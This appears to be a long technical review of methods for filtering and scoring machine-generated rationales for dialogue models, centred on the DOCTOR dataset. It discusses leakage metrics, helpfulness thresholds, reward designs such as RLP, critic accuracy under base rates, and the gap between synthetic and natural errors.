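The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. RORA is the only measure that scores both kinds of rationale with facts above both kinds without them. Adding the answer to the facts also changes its score very little. But this is its designers' own test, and it uses yes-or-no questions, which are the worst case for REV. On ECQA, where each question has its own answer options, REV also ranked the rationales with facts well above the others.

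None of these corrections is easy to apply to conversation. LAS needs predictions that are clearly right or wrong, and RORA needs a short list of possible answers for which to rewrite the rationale. REV's empty rationale would have to state the reply, leaving almost nothing to predict. The leakage test from LAS might be the simplest to adapt. A developer could calculate the reply's probability from the rationale without the conversation, and inspect the rationales that make it suspiciously high. Chae and colleagues relied on their instructions to ChatGPT instead.

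### Choosing a cut-off with hand labels

Another weakness of DOCTOR's filter is its unexplained cut-off, which is easier to fix. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose the cut-off for *RATIONALYST* by labelling a small sample. They wanted rationales for steps that writers leave unstated. For example, if one sentence says that Harry used magic outside school and the next says that he was punished, the missing rationale is that people who break rules get punished. They used Llama 3 8B to insert such rationales into web pages and into worked answers from two question sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ECQA.

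The same model then calculated how well it could predict the text that followed. For a rationale r, the loss is

L(r) = − Σ 0.9^k log P(x_k | r, earlier text)

where x_k is the token k places after the rationale. The weights shrink by a tenth at each step, so the first token counts fully, the one ten places later counts for 0.35, and distant text hardly counts at all. The filter keeps a rationale if it lowers the loss by at least a threshold τ, compared with no rationale. This is again an information gain, with most of the weight on the next few words.

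To choose τ, the researchers labelled 100 examples from the question sets by hand, half of them good and half bad. They wanted 95% of the rationales that passed to be accurate, even if that meant losing many good ones, because new candidates were cheap. They ended up with these thresholds:

| Source | Candidates | Threshold τ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17,566 | 1.2 | 19.5% |
| ECQA | 19,669 | 0.5 | 57.6% |
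| General web pages | 853,200 | 0 | 2.9% |
| StackExchange (question-and-answer sites) | 113,600 | 0 | 29.8% |

The thresholds for the two question sets differ by more than a factor of two, so a value that suits one kind of text may not suit another. On web pages, where the researchers had no labels, they required only that the rationale not make the prediction worse. Even so, only about 3% of the candidates passed, compared with 89% for DOCTOR's filter. The teachers and texts were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that ChatGPT was shown the particular reply it had to explain.

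The filter may miss its 95% accuracy target on real candidates, because the labelled sample was half good and half bad. Suppose a threshold passes 38 of the 50 good examples and two of the 50 bad ones, so that 95% of the examples that pass are good. If only one in five real candidates is good, the same threshold gives about 83%. Two bad examples are also very few to base an estimate on. However, the researchers checked some of the finished model's rationales by hand and found that their accuracy was close to the target.

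They then trained a Llama model on the surviving rationales and used it to choose among possible next steps in another model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by two to six points on each of seven benchmarks. A developer who wanted to improve DOCTOR's filter could copy the labelling step in an afternoon.

### Asking follow-up questions

Helpfulness can also be measured by whether a rationale supports answers to several related questions. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) applies this idea in CREST, a method for training a model on its own rationales. The model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question. It uses each rationale to answer the original question and then a follow-up question about every option, asking whether that option is correct. CREST keeps a rationale if the main answer and at least F − t of the follow-up answers are right, where F is the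 number of options and t is a tolerance that the developer chooses.

This test is stricter than an answer check because solving a multiple-choice question properly involves ruling out the wrong options as well as finding the right one. A vague rationale may be enough to pick the best option but not to reject the others. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training. ReClor tests logical reasoning, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions.

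| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that passed an answer check | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Rationales that also passed the follow-up filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| The same, then training to prefer better rationales | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Bare answers, without rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

The follow-up filter produced three small gains, of between 0.7 and 1.7 points, and it also improved all three results for a second model, Gemma 7B. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked when the filter allowed two follow-up mistakes, and allowing none would have kept only 42% of the rationales. On ReClor, however, training on answers alone worked much better than any method that used rationales.

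Follow-up questions don't solve the problem of leakage, because a rationale that says only "The answer is B" would support the right answer to every follow-up. These questions also require a list of options, and Lee and colleagues leave open-ended questions to later work.

### From filter to training reward

A filter calculates the helpfulness of finished rationales and throws some away. In reinforcement learning, a developer can use the same quantity as a reward, so that the model learns to write rationales with higher scores. Hase and colleagues tried an early version in 2020. For an explanation e of the output y on input x, the reward was

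α P(y | x, e) − (1 − α) P(y | e)

The first term rewards explanations that help the observer, and the second penalises those that reveal the output on their own. The constant α sets the balance. This training was unstable. A related method passed the observer's errors back to the explaining model more directly. It reduced leakage from 86% to 75% in one case, but most of the changes in LAS were too small to distinguish from chance.

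Interest revived in 2025, when reinforcement learning had become the usual way to train reasoning models. It works best where a program can check the answer, which rules out tasks like fiction. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, got around this by rewarding a model for making a real text more probable. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters and a short synopsis of the next chapter, and then writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. The improvement, in percent, is

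I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

If h is the per-token helpfulness ratio, this is 100 × (1 − 1/h). The ratio of 1.35 in the earlier example would be an improvement of 26%, and DOCTOR's cut-off of 0.95 corresponds to a worsening of about 5%. Gurung and Lapata are stricter. They give a plan 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 once it passes 0.05%, 0.9 once it passes 1%, and 1 once it passes 2%.

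These small percentages compound over a chapter, so an improvement of 1% per token makes a 3,000-token chapter about ten trillion times more probable. Such an improvement is also hard to achieve. Before training, the plans from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the real chapters slightly less probable on average. After the model was trained on about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books, human judges preferred the resulting chapters on almost every criterion, both to those from the untrained model and to those from a model trained directly on the books.

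A generic plan, such as one that only describes the chapter as interesting, can still earn a reward. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore adds a contrastive term, which lowers the reward if the plan also raises the probability of a random chapter from another book. A generic plan then gains little, because its effects on the two chapters cancel out. The same comparison would suit DOCTOR's filter. If a rationale makes Tom's reply more probable but does the same for replies from unrelated conversations, it has probably only made Cosmo more likely to produce ordinary chat.

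Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the idea to ordinary text during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token. The model pauses at some point in a document, writes a thought c, and then predicts the next token x_t. The reward is the information gain:

r(c) = log P(x_t | earlier text, c) − log P_old(x_t | earlier text)

P_old comes from a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, which predicts without using a thought. The method requires no answer key or judge, so almost any document can serve as training data.

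They tested it on Qwen3-1.7B and on a larger model, Nemotron Nano 12B, using mathematics and science benchmarks. "Later training" means an identical course of worked solutions and checkable problems for every version:

| Model | Average score | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
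| Nemotron 12B, original | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The computing power used to write thoughts doesn't explain the gain. In another test using equal amounts of computation, the smaller model scored 43.4 after RLP on 170 million tokens and 38.0 after ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. For the larger model, RLP's advantage shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after later training. Ordinary reasoning training would apparently have taught it much of what it gained from RLP.

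Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the lag in P_old helps to stop the model from exploiting the reward. In the algorithm as published, though, P_old has no effect on what the model learns. For each position, the model writes G thoughts (usually 16), and training depends on how each one compares with the group's average:

A_i = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − average r)

Because log P_old is the same for every thought in the group, it cancels in the subtraction. Training therefore reinforces whichever thoughts make the next token most probable, even when all 16 make it less probable than no thought would. Gurung and Lapata's thresholds avoid this: when no plan in a group helps, every plan gets a reward of zero and none is reinforced.

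All these rewards except the 2020 one have an important advantage over DOCTOR's filter. The model writes its plan or thought before it is shown the real text, so if it names what comes next, it has predicted the answer rather than copied it. ChatGPT was given the reply when it wrote rationales for DOCTOR, so a high ratio there may reflect copying.

### The scoring model and the single reply

The helpfulness ratio depends on both the rationale and the model that calculates it. If a strong model can already infer that Maya needs another way to the airport, a rationale stating this adds nothing. A weak model may fail to connect the trains with Tom's offer even with the rationale.

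RORA scores depend on the model used to calculate them. Jiang and colleagues scored rationales on StrategyQA with T5-base and with DeBERTa. Human-written facts scored 0.115 with T5-base and 0.381 with DeBERTa, while rationales from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.100 and 0.232. Both scoring models ranked the sources in the same order, with GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, the human facts, Llama 2 and a small T5 model. Rankings may therefore stay the same when the scoring model changes, but a fixed cut-off like 0.95 needs to be reset.

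Agreement on individual explanations is much weaker. Hase and colleagues took the place of the T5 observer for 600 examples. Of the 159 explanations that had corrected T5's prediction, only 50 also corrected the human observer's, and 104 made no difference, often because the person could already tell the answer from the question. A filter based on a small model will tend to favour explanations that help only small models. That may be appropriate if the student is equally small, but DOCTOR's rationales also went to ChatGPT, which was far more capable than Cosmo.

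The other problem is that the ratio uses only one reply, although a conversation usually allows several good ones. Chae and colleagues had people examine 600 of DOCTOR's rationales, which it generated without access to the real reply. The judges found that 16.3% did not fit that reply. A third of those, about 5% of the total, were plausible but led to a different reply. The helpfulness filter would probably reject many rationales like these. The problem was likely smaller for the training data, because ChatGPT's input included the reply it had to explain.

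Using only one reply also favours leakage. Suppose Cosmo gives a probability of 0.2 to each of three good replies to Maya: offering to drive her, suggesting a taxi, and suggesting that she stay at an airport hotel tonight. The remaining 0.4 goes to replies that miss the point. The sound rationale, that no train will get her there in time, can at best eliminate the poor replies, which raises each good one to 0.33, a ratio of 1.67 for the whole reply. A rationale suggesting that Tom might drive her could raise that reply to 0.9 and leave 0.05 for each of the other two. Its ratio is 4.5 if Tom offers to drive and 0.25 if he suggests a taxi.

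Nothing in the conversation favours driving over a taxi, so a writer can reliably pick the right one only by looking at the reply. When several replies are equally good, an unusually high ratio may indicate leakage, so a filter could have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A better solution would be to add up the probabilities of all the good replies before calculating the ratio. Both rationales in the example raise that total from 0.6 to 1, so both would score 1.67, and naming the actual reply would bring no advantage. However, a person or another model would have to write the alternative replies and check that they are good.

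## How well do the filters catch bad explanations?

Chae and colleagues report that the critic used as DOCTOR's consistency filter correctly classified 93.38% of about 1,000 held-out examples, half of them hand-picked good rationales and half counterfactual ones. This is the only accuracy figure for the consistency filter, and the paper gives none for the helpfulness filter. The best direct evidence for either filter comes from people comparing rationales that passed it with rationales that failed it.

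### What the 93% measures

The test measures how well the critic can distinguish rationales based on the whole conversation from those based only on the last turn. It includes none of the mistakes ChatGPT makes when given the whole conversation, which are the mistakes a developer needs to remove.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which way the critic errs. A score of 93.38% leaves about 66 mistakes in 1,000, and Chae and colleagues don't report how many were bad rationales accepted and how many were good ones rejected. On a test set that is half good and half bad, a critic that accepted 13% of the bad rationales and rejected no good ones would get this score, and so would one that rejected 13% of the good rationales and accepted no bad ones. On real data, where most rationales are good, the second critic would make more mistakes than the first if their error rates stayed the same.

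### People compare passed and rejected rationales

For the human test, Chae and colleagues sampled 100 conversations for which one rationale had passed a filter and another had failed it. Judges recruited online saw both and chose the better one on each of four criteria. The table shows how often they chose the rationale that had passed:

| Criterion | Consistency filter | Helpfulness filter |
|---|---|---|
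| Consistency | 71% | 59% |
| Helpfulness | 53% | 74% |
| Specificity | 64% | 63% |
| Overall | 60% | 61% |

Each filter did best on the property it was built to measure. The consistency filter made almost no difference to helpfulness (53 to 47), the only result in the table that the paper does not mark as statistically significant. This is reassuring, because a critic that had only learned to recognise generally good rationales should have won on helpfulness too. But the consistency filter did win on specificity, by 64 to 36, which fits the suspicion that it favours detail and coverage as well as truth.

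The helpfulness filter's effect on consistency is harder to interpret. Judges found rationales that passed the filter more consistent than those that failed, by 59 to 41, perhaps because a rationale that contradicts the conversation also tends to make the real reply less likely. But the critic rejected almost the same share of rationales in both groups. Either the critic misses inconsistencies that people notice, or the judges let a rationale's helpfulness influence how consistent they found it. The difference may also be partly luck. With one verdict per conversation, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, so the researchers presumably counted each judge's vote separately or used a one-sided test.

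The paper does not report the filter's precision (the share of rejected rationales that are bad) or recall (the share of bad rationales that it rejects) on ChatGPT's natural errors. A win rate measures neither, because a rejected rationale can lose to a better one when both are good, or beat a worse one when both are bad.

With some simplifying assumptions, the win rate does provide a clue. Suppose that every rationale is either consistent or inconsistent, and that judges guess when both are the same. Let p be the share of rejected rationales that are inconsistent, q the share of passed ones that are, and a the probability that a judge picks correctly when only one of the two is consistent. The passed rationale then wins with probability

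½ + (a − ½)(p − q)

If judges never err, a is 1, and a win rate of 71% means that p − q is 0.42. Inconsistency is then 42 percentage points more common among the rejected rationales than among those that passed. If judges sometimes err, the difference must be larger. But the formula gives only the difference between p and q, which isn't enough to calculate recall.

### How many of the rejections are right?

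Combining the critic's accuracy with its rejection rate gives an estimate of how many rejections are correct. The following calculation is an illustration, because it relies on two untested assumptions: that the critic is equally accurate on good and bad rationales, and that it is as accurate on ChatGPT's ordinary rationales as on the test set.

If b is the true share of inconsistent rationales, the critic rejects 93.38% of those and wrongly rejects 6.62% of the rest. Together these must make up the 15.78% of candidates that it actually rejected:

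0.9338b + 0.0662(1 − b) = 0.1578

This gives b = 0.106. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 1,056 would be bad and 8,944 good:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 986 | 592 | 1,578 |
| Kept | 70 | 8,352 | 8,422 |

About 62% of the rejections would be correct, even though the critic is right 93% of the time. Good rationales are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces hundreds of false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the remaining rationales would be bad.

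Other assumptions fit the same rejection rate. The first three rows of this table also fit the score of 93.38%, and differ only in how the critic's mistakes divide between good and bad rationales:

| Bad rationales caught | Good rationales rejected | Share of all candidates that are bad | Rejections that are correct | Bad among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.4% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 62% | 0.8% |
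| 86.8% | 0% | 18.2% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 13.2% | 2.9% | 19% | 0% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 21.1% | 67% | 12.5% |

So precision could be anywhere from 19% to 100% with the same headline accuracy. The human test makes the low end unlikely. If only 19% of the rejected rationales were inconsistent and all the passed ones were consistent, even perfect judges would have preferred the passed ones only about 59% of the time, unless they also responded to differences of degree. The actual judges preferred the passed ones 71% of the time. The first row fits that result if judges picked correctly in about 84% of the pairs where only one rationale was consistent.

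The most doubtful assumption is that the critic does as well on natural errors as on artificial ones. The last row assumes that it catches only half of the natural errors. Precision hardly changes, but one in eight of the surviving rationales is bad, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before. The researchers couldn't detect this from the rejection rate, because a critic that misses half of a large number of errors can reject as many rationales as one that catches nearly all of a small number.

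The paper's test of different rationale lengths also gives some evidence about the true error rate. Workers gave ChatGPT's unfiltered three-step rationales a consistency score of 91.2. If that means 91.2% were consistent, 8.8% were not, which is close to the 10.6% in the illustration. But the paper doesn't explain the scale, and the score could instead be an average rating out of 100, which wouldn't show how many rationales were inconsistent.

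### Reading the rejected rationales

Chae and colleagues print two rationales that the consistency filter rejected, presumably to show it working well. Neither contradicts its conversation.

One is the rationale about the broken phone, which the critic nearly accepted, with a probability of 0.48. Its first point comes from the conversation and its second from the real reply. Only the third, about what the customer might say next, is speculation, and it is worded as a possibility.

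The critic was much more confident about the other rationale, the one about the bus pass, giving it a probability of only 0.10. Yet the conversation gives some support to that rationale's guess that the passenger might want to compare the sticker with a regular pass. Earlier, the passenger hears that a regular monthly pass costs $65 and asks whether there is anything cheaper. The guess is therefore a sensible reading of the whole conversation, which is what the researchers wanted from a rationale.

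Both rejected rationales are weaker than the ones that passed, because one speculates about an answer nobody has given and the other covers only the end of the conversation. A judge forced to choose would probably prefer the ones that passed, and might well call them more consistent. The passed rationales can therefore win 71% of comparisons even if many of the filter's rejections are false alarms.

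Both rejections would be correct under a stricter definition, in which a rationale is inconsistent whenever it adds something the conversation does not establish. But the rationale about Viggo's coffee mug would then fail too, and it passed both filters and appears in the paper as a sample of the finished dataset. Rationales are supposed to supply what speakers leave unsaid, so they have to add something, and the critic's training data contains no rule for how much is too much.

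The helpfulness filter rewards rationales that leak the reply. In the printed example, from the conversation about library books, the mother replies that she is happy to help find enjoyable ones. The rationale that passed ends by suggesting that she might want to communicate that she "is happy to help find books that Person A will enjoy", which is the reply with the pronouns changed. Judges had to choose the rationale that was more helpful in predicting the reply, and that question also favors a paraphrase of it. Some of the 74 to 26 result may therefore reflect leakage.

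### What happened in summarisation

Researchers who check summaries of news articles faced the same problem several years before DOCTOR. A summary, like a rationale, should agree with the text it is about, and labelled errors were scarce. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore created errors by changing sentences from news articles according to rules, such as swapping one name, number or pronoun for another or inserting a "not". They chose the rules after studying real errors. For good examples, they used original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. They produced about a million examples.

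Kryściński and colleagues then tested their classifier on 503 summary sentences from real systems, which they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent sentences, was 74%, where guessing would give 50%. This was still far better than the roughly 52% scored by classifiers trained on existing human-made datasets for related tasks. When they read the remaining mistakes, they found that most involved errors of common sense in the summaries. People spot these errors easily, but simple rules can't generate them, so the training data had none.

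Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured the gap directly by testing the same classifiers on artificial and real errors. They generated some artificial errors with the rules just described and others with a paraphrasing model, taking its tenth-best paraphrase of a correct summary because that was likely to contain a mistake. The paraphrasing method is closer to DOCTOR's, because both use a language model in a way that makes mistakes likely.

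The table shows balanced accuracy for a classifier that judges a whole summary at once. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries compress an article into one sentence.

| Training errors | CNN/Daily Mail, artificial | CNN/Daily Mail, real | XSum, artificial | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by rule | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |

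Every classifier scored above 90% on new artificial errors of the kind it had trained on. On real errors, they scored 24 to 45 points lower, and on XSum they did little better than guessing. Classifiers trained on a model's own mistakes instead of rule-generated errors still did worse on real errors.

Goyal and Durrett also read the errors and found that about 60% of those in XSum summaries were invented facts that appear nowhere in the article, while the rules mostly rearranged names and numbers already there. Real CNN/Daily Mail errors tended to come from merging two events into one sentence. For example, one summary described two boys as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there.

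When trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, the same classifier improved to 65.6% on real errors, and a version trained on highlights of the exact words that were wrong reached 78.7%. But the best classifier trained on these labels scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, so even real errors can be poor training data when they come from a different kind of text. This matters for DOCTOR because its critic was trained on machine-written conversations and then used to screen mostly human-made ones.

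As training went on, the critic's accuracy on artificial errors rose steadily, while its accuracy on real ones fluctuated. A developer who decides when to stop training by looking only at artificial errors therefore can't tell whether the critic is getting better at catching real ones. Chae and colleagues' validation set, like their test set, contained only artificial errors.

The summarisation results don't carry over to DOCTOR in detail, because the summarisation classifiers are smaller, their texts are news articles, and ChatGPT's counterfactual rationales are more varied than swapped names. But the results still make it unsafe to treat 93% as an estimate of accuracy on natural errors.

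### Injected errors in newer work

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give the general reason for such gaps. They divide test sets for detecting unsupported claims into three groups: natural sets, with errors that models made while doing the intended task; synthetic sets, with errors that someone inserted; and semi-natural sets, with errors that models made under conditions designed to provoke them. One of their semi-natural examples withholds the text needed to answer a question, much as Chae and colleagues withheld the earlier turns. Belikova and Rykov warn that semi-natural data contains too many of the errors that the special condition causes, and so doesn't represent ordinary use.

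Better coverage of real errors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested small models on multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The researchers inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, and followed each error with a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. To test a model, they cut off a solution right after its first error, had the model continue, and checked whether it wrote the admission.

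The Qwen2.5 model recognized inserted errors in Sudoku 94% of the time, but it recognized only 8% of the errors that the same base model made naturally after training on clean solutions. For the Gemma 3 model on multiplication, the rate fell from 83% on inserted errors to 20% on natural ones. The best result on natural errors was 78%, for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, compared with 100% on inserted errors. For multiplication, the inserted errors included nearly all the natural ones, so a lack of examples can't explain the drop. Natural errors may be harder to recognize because they arise in contexts that make them look right to the model, while inserted errors are placed at random.

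These models had to interrupt their own reasoning, which is harder than judging a finished text, so a separate critic might lose less. The researchers also tried having language models write more realistic errors, as Chae and colleagues did, but found the errors hard to control. The text often included an open acknowledgment of the mistake, or the mistake looked implausible.

Critics trained on one set of artificial errors can also do poorly on another. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect false answers. When trained on a medical dataset, the model was 78% accurate on that dataset and 59% accurate on a general one. When trained on the general dataset, it was 79% accurate on that dataset and 64% accurate on the medical one. A model trained on both did well on both, so variety in the bad examples seems to help.

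The strongest evidence for training on artificial errors comes from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It describes a detector for false claims in peer reviews, the reports that researchers write about each other's papers. A language model used a detailed hierarchy of error types to rewrite individual sentences in real reviews so that they misdescribed the paper. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B to find the altered reviews.

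A manual check of 1,161 real reviews, done to test the detector on natural errors, found 20 false claims. The detector caught all 20, although it was trained only on artificial errors from a different conference. With so few cases, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the clean material. If that figure refers to whole reviews, the detector raised roughly 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained a real error. On a balanced set of artificial errors, a detector of the same size was right 96% of the time when it flagged a review.

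This is a more extreme case of the base-rate effect in the illustration, because fewer than 2% of the real reviews contained an error. The false-alarm rate was also higher, at 22% on real reviews compared with the roughly 4% implied by the balanced results. Lin and colleagues read some of the flagged passages and found that reviewers were often quoting exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing, which the artificial data had not prepared the detector to handle.

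Whether such a detector is good enough depends on its use. 250 false alarms would be too many for an editor who has to investigate every flag. A developer with ten candidate rationales per turn could lose a fifth of the good ones without much harm, provided that the losses were random. If the filter mainly removes one type of good rationale, such as short ones about a single turn, the student will be trained on too few of that type.

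Another approach is to make the artificial errors harder to catch as the critic improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write flawed reasoning steps that a critic will accept, while training the critic to catch them. When they used the resulting critic to guide a model solving mathematics problems, the solver's accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the best existing critic, and 5.3 points higher on types of problem outside the training data. This evidence is indirect, because better solutions don't show which errors the critic catches, but it suggests that a fixed set of bad examples, such as DOCTOR's 6,000, leaves room for improvement.

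### What a proper test would report

Tests on natural errors are still uncommon because someone has to find the errors first. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which describes a system for auditing language models' reasoning about software security flaws, measures its judge on inserted errors because no labels exist for natural ones. For DOCTOR, the labelling would be manageable. People would read a random sample of ChatGPT's ordinary rationales, some that the filter rejected and some that it kept, and mark each as consistent or not without knowing the filter's decision.

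An evaluation of a filter should report both the share of bad rationales it rejects and the share of good ones it rejects by mistake. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) makes a similar separation for models that check mathematical solutions, reporting how often they find the error in flawed solutions and how often they accept fully correct ones.

The kept rationales need most of the labelling effort. Suppose that people label 200 rejected rationales and find 124 of them bad, or 62%, and that they label 800 kept ones and find 40 bad, or 5%. The filter kept more than five times as many rationales as it rejected, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

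recall = (0.1578 × 0.62) / (0.1578 × 0.62 + 0.8422 × 0.05) = 0.70

An error rate of only 5% among the kept rationales means the filter misses 30% of all the bad ones. With 40 bad rationales in a sample of 800, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.7%, which puts recall between about 63% and 76%. A sample of 100 kept rationales would be nearly useless for estimating recall.

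The test should also break the results down by type of error. When Mittal and Arike tested judges on altered mathematical solutions, the judges detected 95% of changes to an operator, such as a plus sign, and 81% of moderate rewordings of a step. A critic's overall recall therefore depends on the mix of errors in the sample. For conversations, useful categories would include wrong facts, remarks attributed to the wrong speaker and unsupported motives. Labellers will need a written rule for the last category, or they will disagree about cases like the bus pass.

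The helpfulness filter needs its own version of the test. Judges could mark whether a rationale gives a reason for the reply, only restates it, or does neither. The share of passing rationales that only restate the reply would show how much of the 74 to 26 result came from leakage.

Finally, the test errors have to come from the teacher that the developer is using. According to *OPV* (2025), most models that reason at length now score above 90 out of 100 at telling whether a solution in the ProcessBench collection contains an error. Those solutions came from models that did not reason at length, which tend to make more elementary mistakes. Newer teachers make subtler mistakes, so a critic's recall on ChatGPT's rationales from 2023 would be a poor guide to its recall on rationales from a 2026 model.

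## Does filtering produce a better student?

Filtering out bad rationales is useful only if it produces a better student. Chae and colleagues tested this by comparing students trained on accepted rationales with students trained on rejected ones, and by comparing DOCTOR with its own teacher. They did not train a student on unfiltered rationales, which would have been the most direct test.

### Training on passed or rejected rationales

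For each filter, Chae and colleagues trained one student only on rationales that had passed and another only on rationales that had failed. Both got the same number of rationales for the same conversations. ChatGPT then used each student's rationales to write replies to conversations from DailyDialog, and people chose between the replies. The table shows how often they preferred the one based on the student trained on passed rationales:

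| Criterion | Consistency filter | Helpfulness filter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70% | 67% (see below) |
| Consistent | 58% | 57% |
| Specific | 47% | 51% |
| Engaging | 56% | 56% |

The paper reports 67% against 36% for the helpfulness filter's effect on naturalness, which adds up to 103%. One number is presumably a misprint. The real split is probably 67 to 33 or 64 to 36, and either would be a clear win for the filter.

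The two columns are almost the same. When people compared the rationales themselves, each filter did best on the property it was built to measure. That difference doesn't appear in the replies, and neither does the consistency filter's advantage in specificity. Both filters mainly made replies more natural. This may be because rejected rationales often discuss the reply as if someone had already given it, as the one about the broken phone does. A student that learns this habit could lead ChatGPT to answer a question nobody has asked.

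The paper labels the students trained on rejects as "without" the filter, which exaggerates what the filter does. A developer who skipped the consistency filter would train on all the candidates, and only 15.78% of those are rejects. If the preference for the filtered student shrank in proportion, its lead of 20 points over an even split would become about 3 points:

20 × 0.1578 = 3.2

People would then prefer its replies 53% of the time instead of 70%. Distinguishing 53% from chance would take roughly a thousand comparisons. The real effect may not be proportional, but the published test shows only that rejected rationales make worse training data than accepted ones. It doesn't measure how much harm they do when they make up a minority of the training data.

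### DOCTOR against its teacher

Chae and colleagues also had ChatGPT write its own rationales, using the same five worked examples as before but without seeing the real reply, and then answer with their help. They measured how closely the answers matched the real ones with BLEU-1, a score out of 100 based on shared words:

| Rationale given to ChatGPT | DailyDialog | DREAM | MuTual | Reflect-9K |
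|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| ChatGPT's own | 18.2 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| DOCTOR's | 19.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 18.5 |

DOCTOR did best on all four collections, although it is far smaller than ChatGPT. In human votes on DailyDialog, replies based on its rationales beat those based on ChatGPT's by 67 to 33 for naturalness and 58 to 42 for specificity. The lead for consistency, 54 to 46, was not statistically significant. When people judged the rationales instead of the replies, they rated DOCTOR's more consistent by 73 to 27 but did not clearly prefer them overall (54 to 46).

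Chae and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's rationales are unreliable without a filter, but the filters are only one difference between DOCTOR and ChatGPT. DOCTOR trained on hundreds of thousands of rationales that ChatGPT had written with access to the real reply. It could learn from these how such conversations usually continue, even without filtering. It also trained on conversations from the first three collections in the table. On Reflect-9K, which it had not trained on, it beat using no rationale by 1.3 points for single words and by almost nothing for four-word sequences (1.16 against 1.12).

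People also checked 600 of DOCTOR's rationales for DailyDialog. They judged that 81.2% fitted both the conversation and the real reply, 12.3% only the conversation, 1.5% only the reply and 4.0% neither. (These add up to 99%.) So about 5.5% were inconsistent with the conversation. When a rationale fitted both, ChatGPT's reply was almost always coherent. These are good results for a small model, but nobody did the same check on a student trained without filters, which might also have scored 81%.

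Training one more student on the same number of randomly chosen candidates would have settled the question. Later studies of other tasks include this comparison.

### Selecting a few rationales from many

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, tested whether a small, carefully chosen set of rationales could beat the full set. Their teacher was text-davinci-002, which solved only 40% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The students were Flan-T5 models with between 60 million and 3 billion parameters. Their method, MoRSD, selects rationales in three steps:

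1. It removes rationales with wrong answers until the share of correct ones reaches a chosen level.
2. It removes near-duplicates until each question has six rationales left.
3. It keeps the three that have the lowest "rationale difficulty".

For a question q, rationale r and correct answer a, the difficulty is

RD = perplexity(a | r, q) / perplexity(a | q)

This is one divided by the per-token helpfulness ratio, so the third step keeps the most helpful rationales. DOCTOR's filter scored rationales with a separate dialogue model and applied a fixed cut-off. MoRSD instead ranks the candidates for each question, using the student that will learn from them to score how helpful they are.

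For the 250-million-parameter student, selection raised average accuracy on eight datasets by 6.0 points. Most of that gain came from one task, tracking objects as people swap them, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 99.6%. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 2.2 points. The smallest student showed a similar pattern, gaining 4.5 points overall and 2.1 without that task.

Yan and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. For the smallest student, average accuracy on seven datasets fell by 3.1 points without the accuracy step, 3.9 without the difficulty step and 4.2 without the diversity step. So removing near-duplicates seems to matter at least as much as removing errors. But the test sets are small and the scores are low. On one of them, the student trained with the full method answered 14 of 152 questions correctly, and the one trained without the difficulty step answered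 three correctly.

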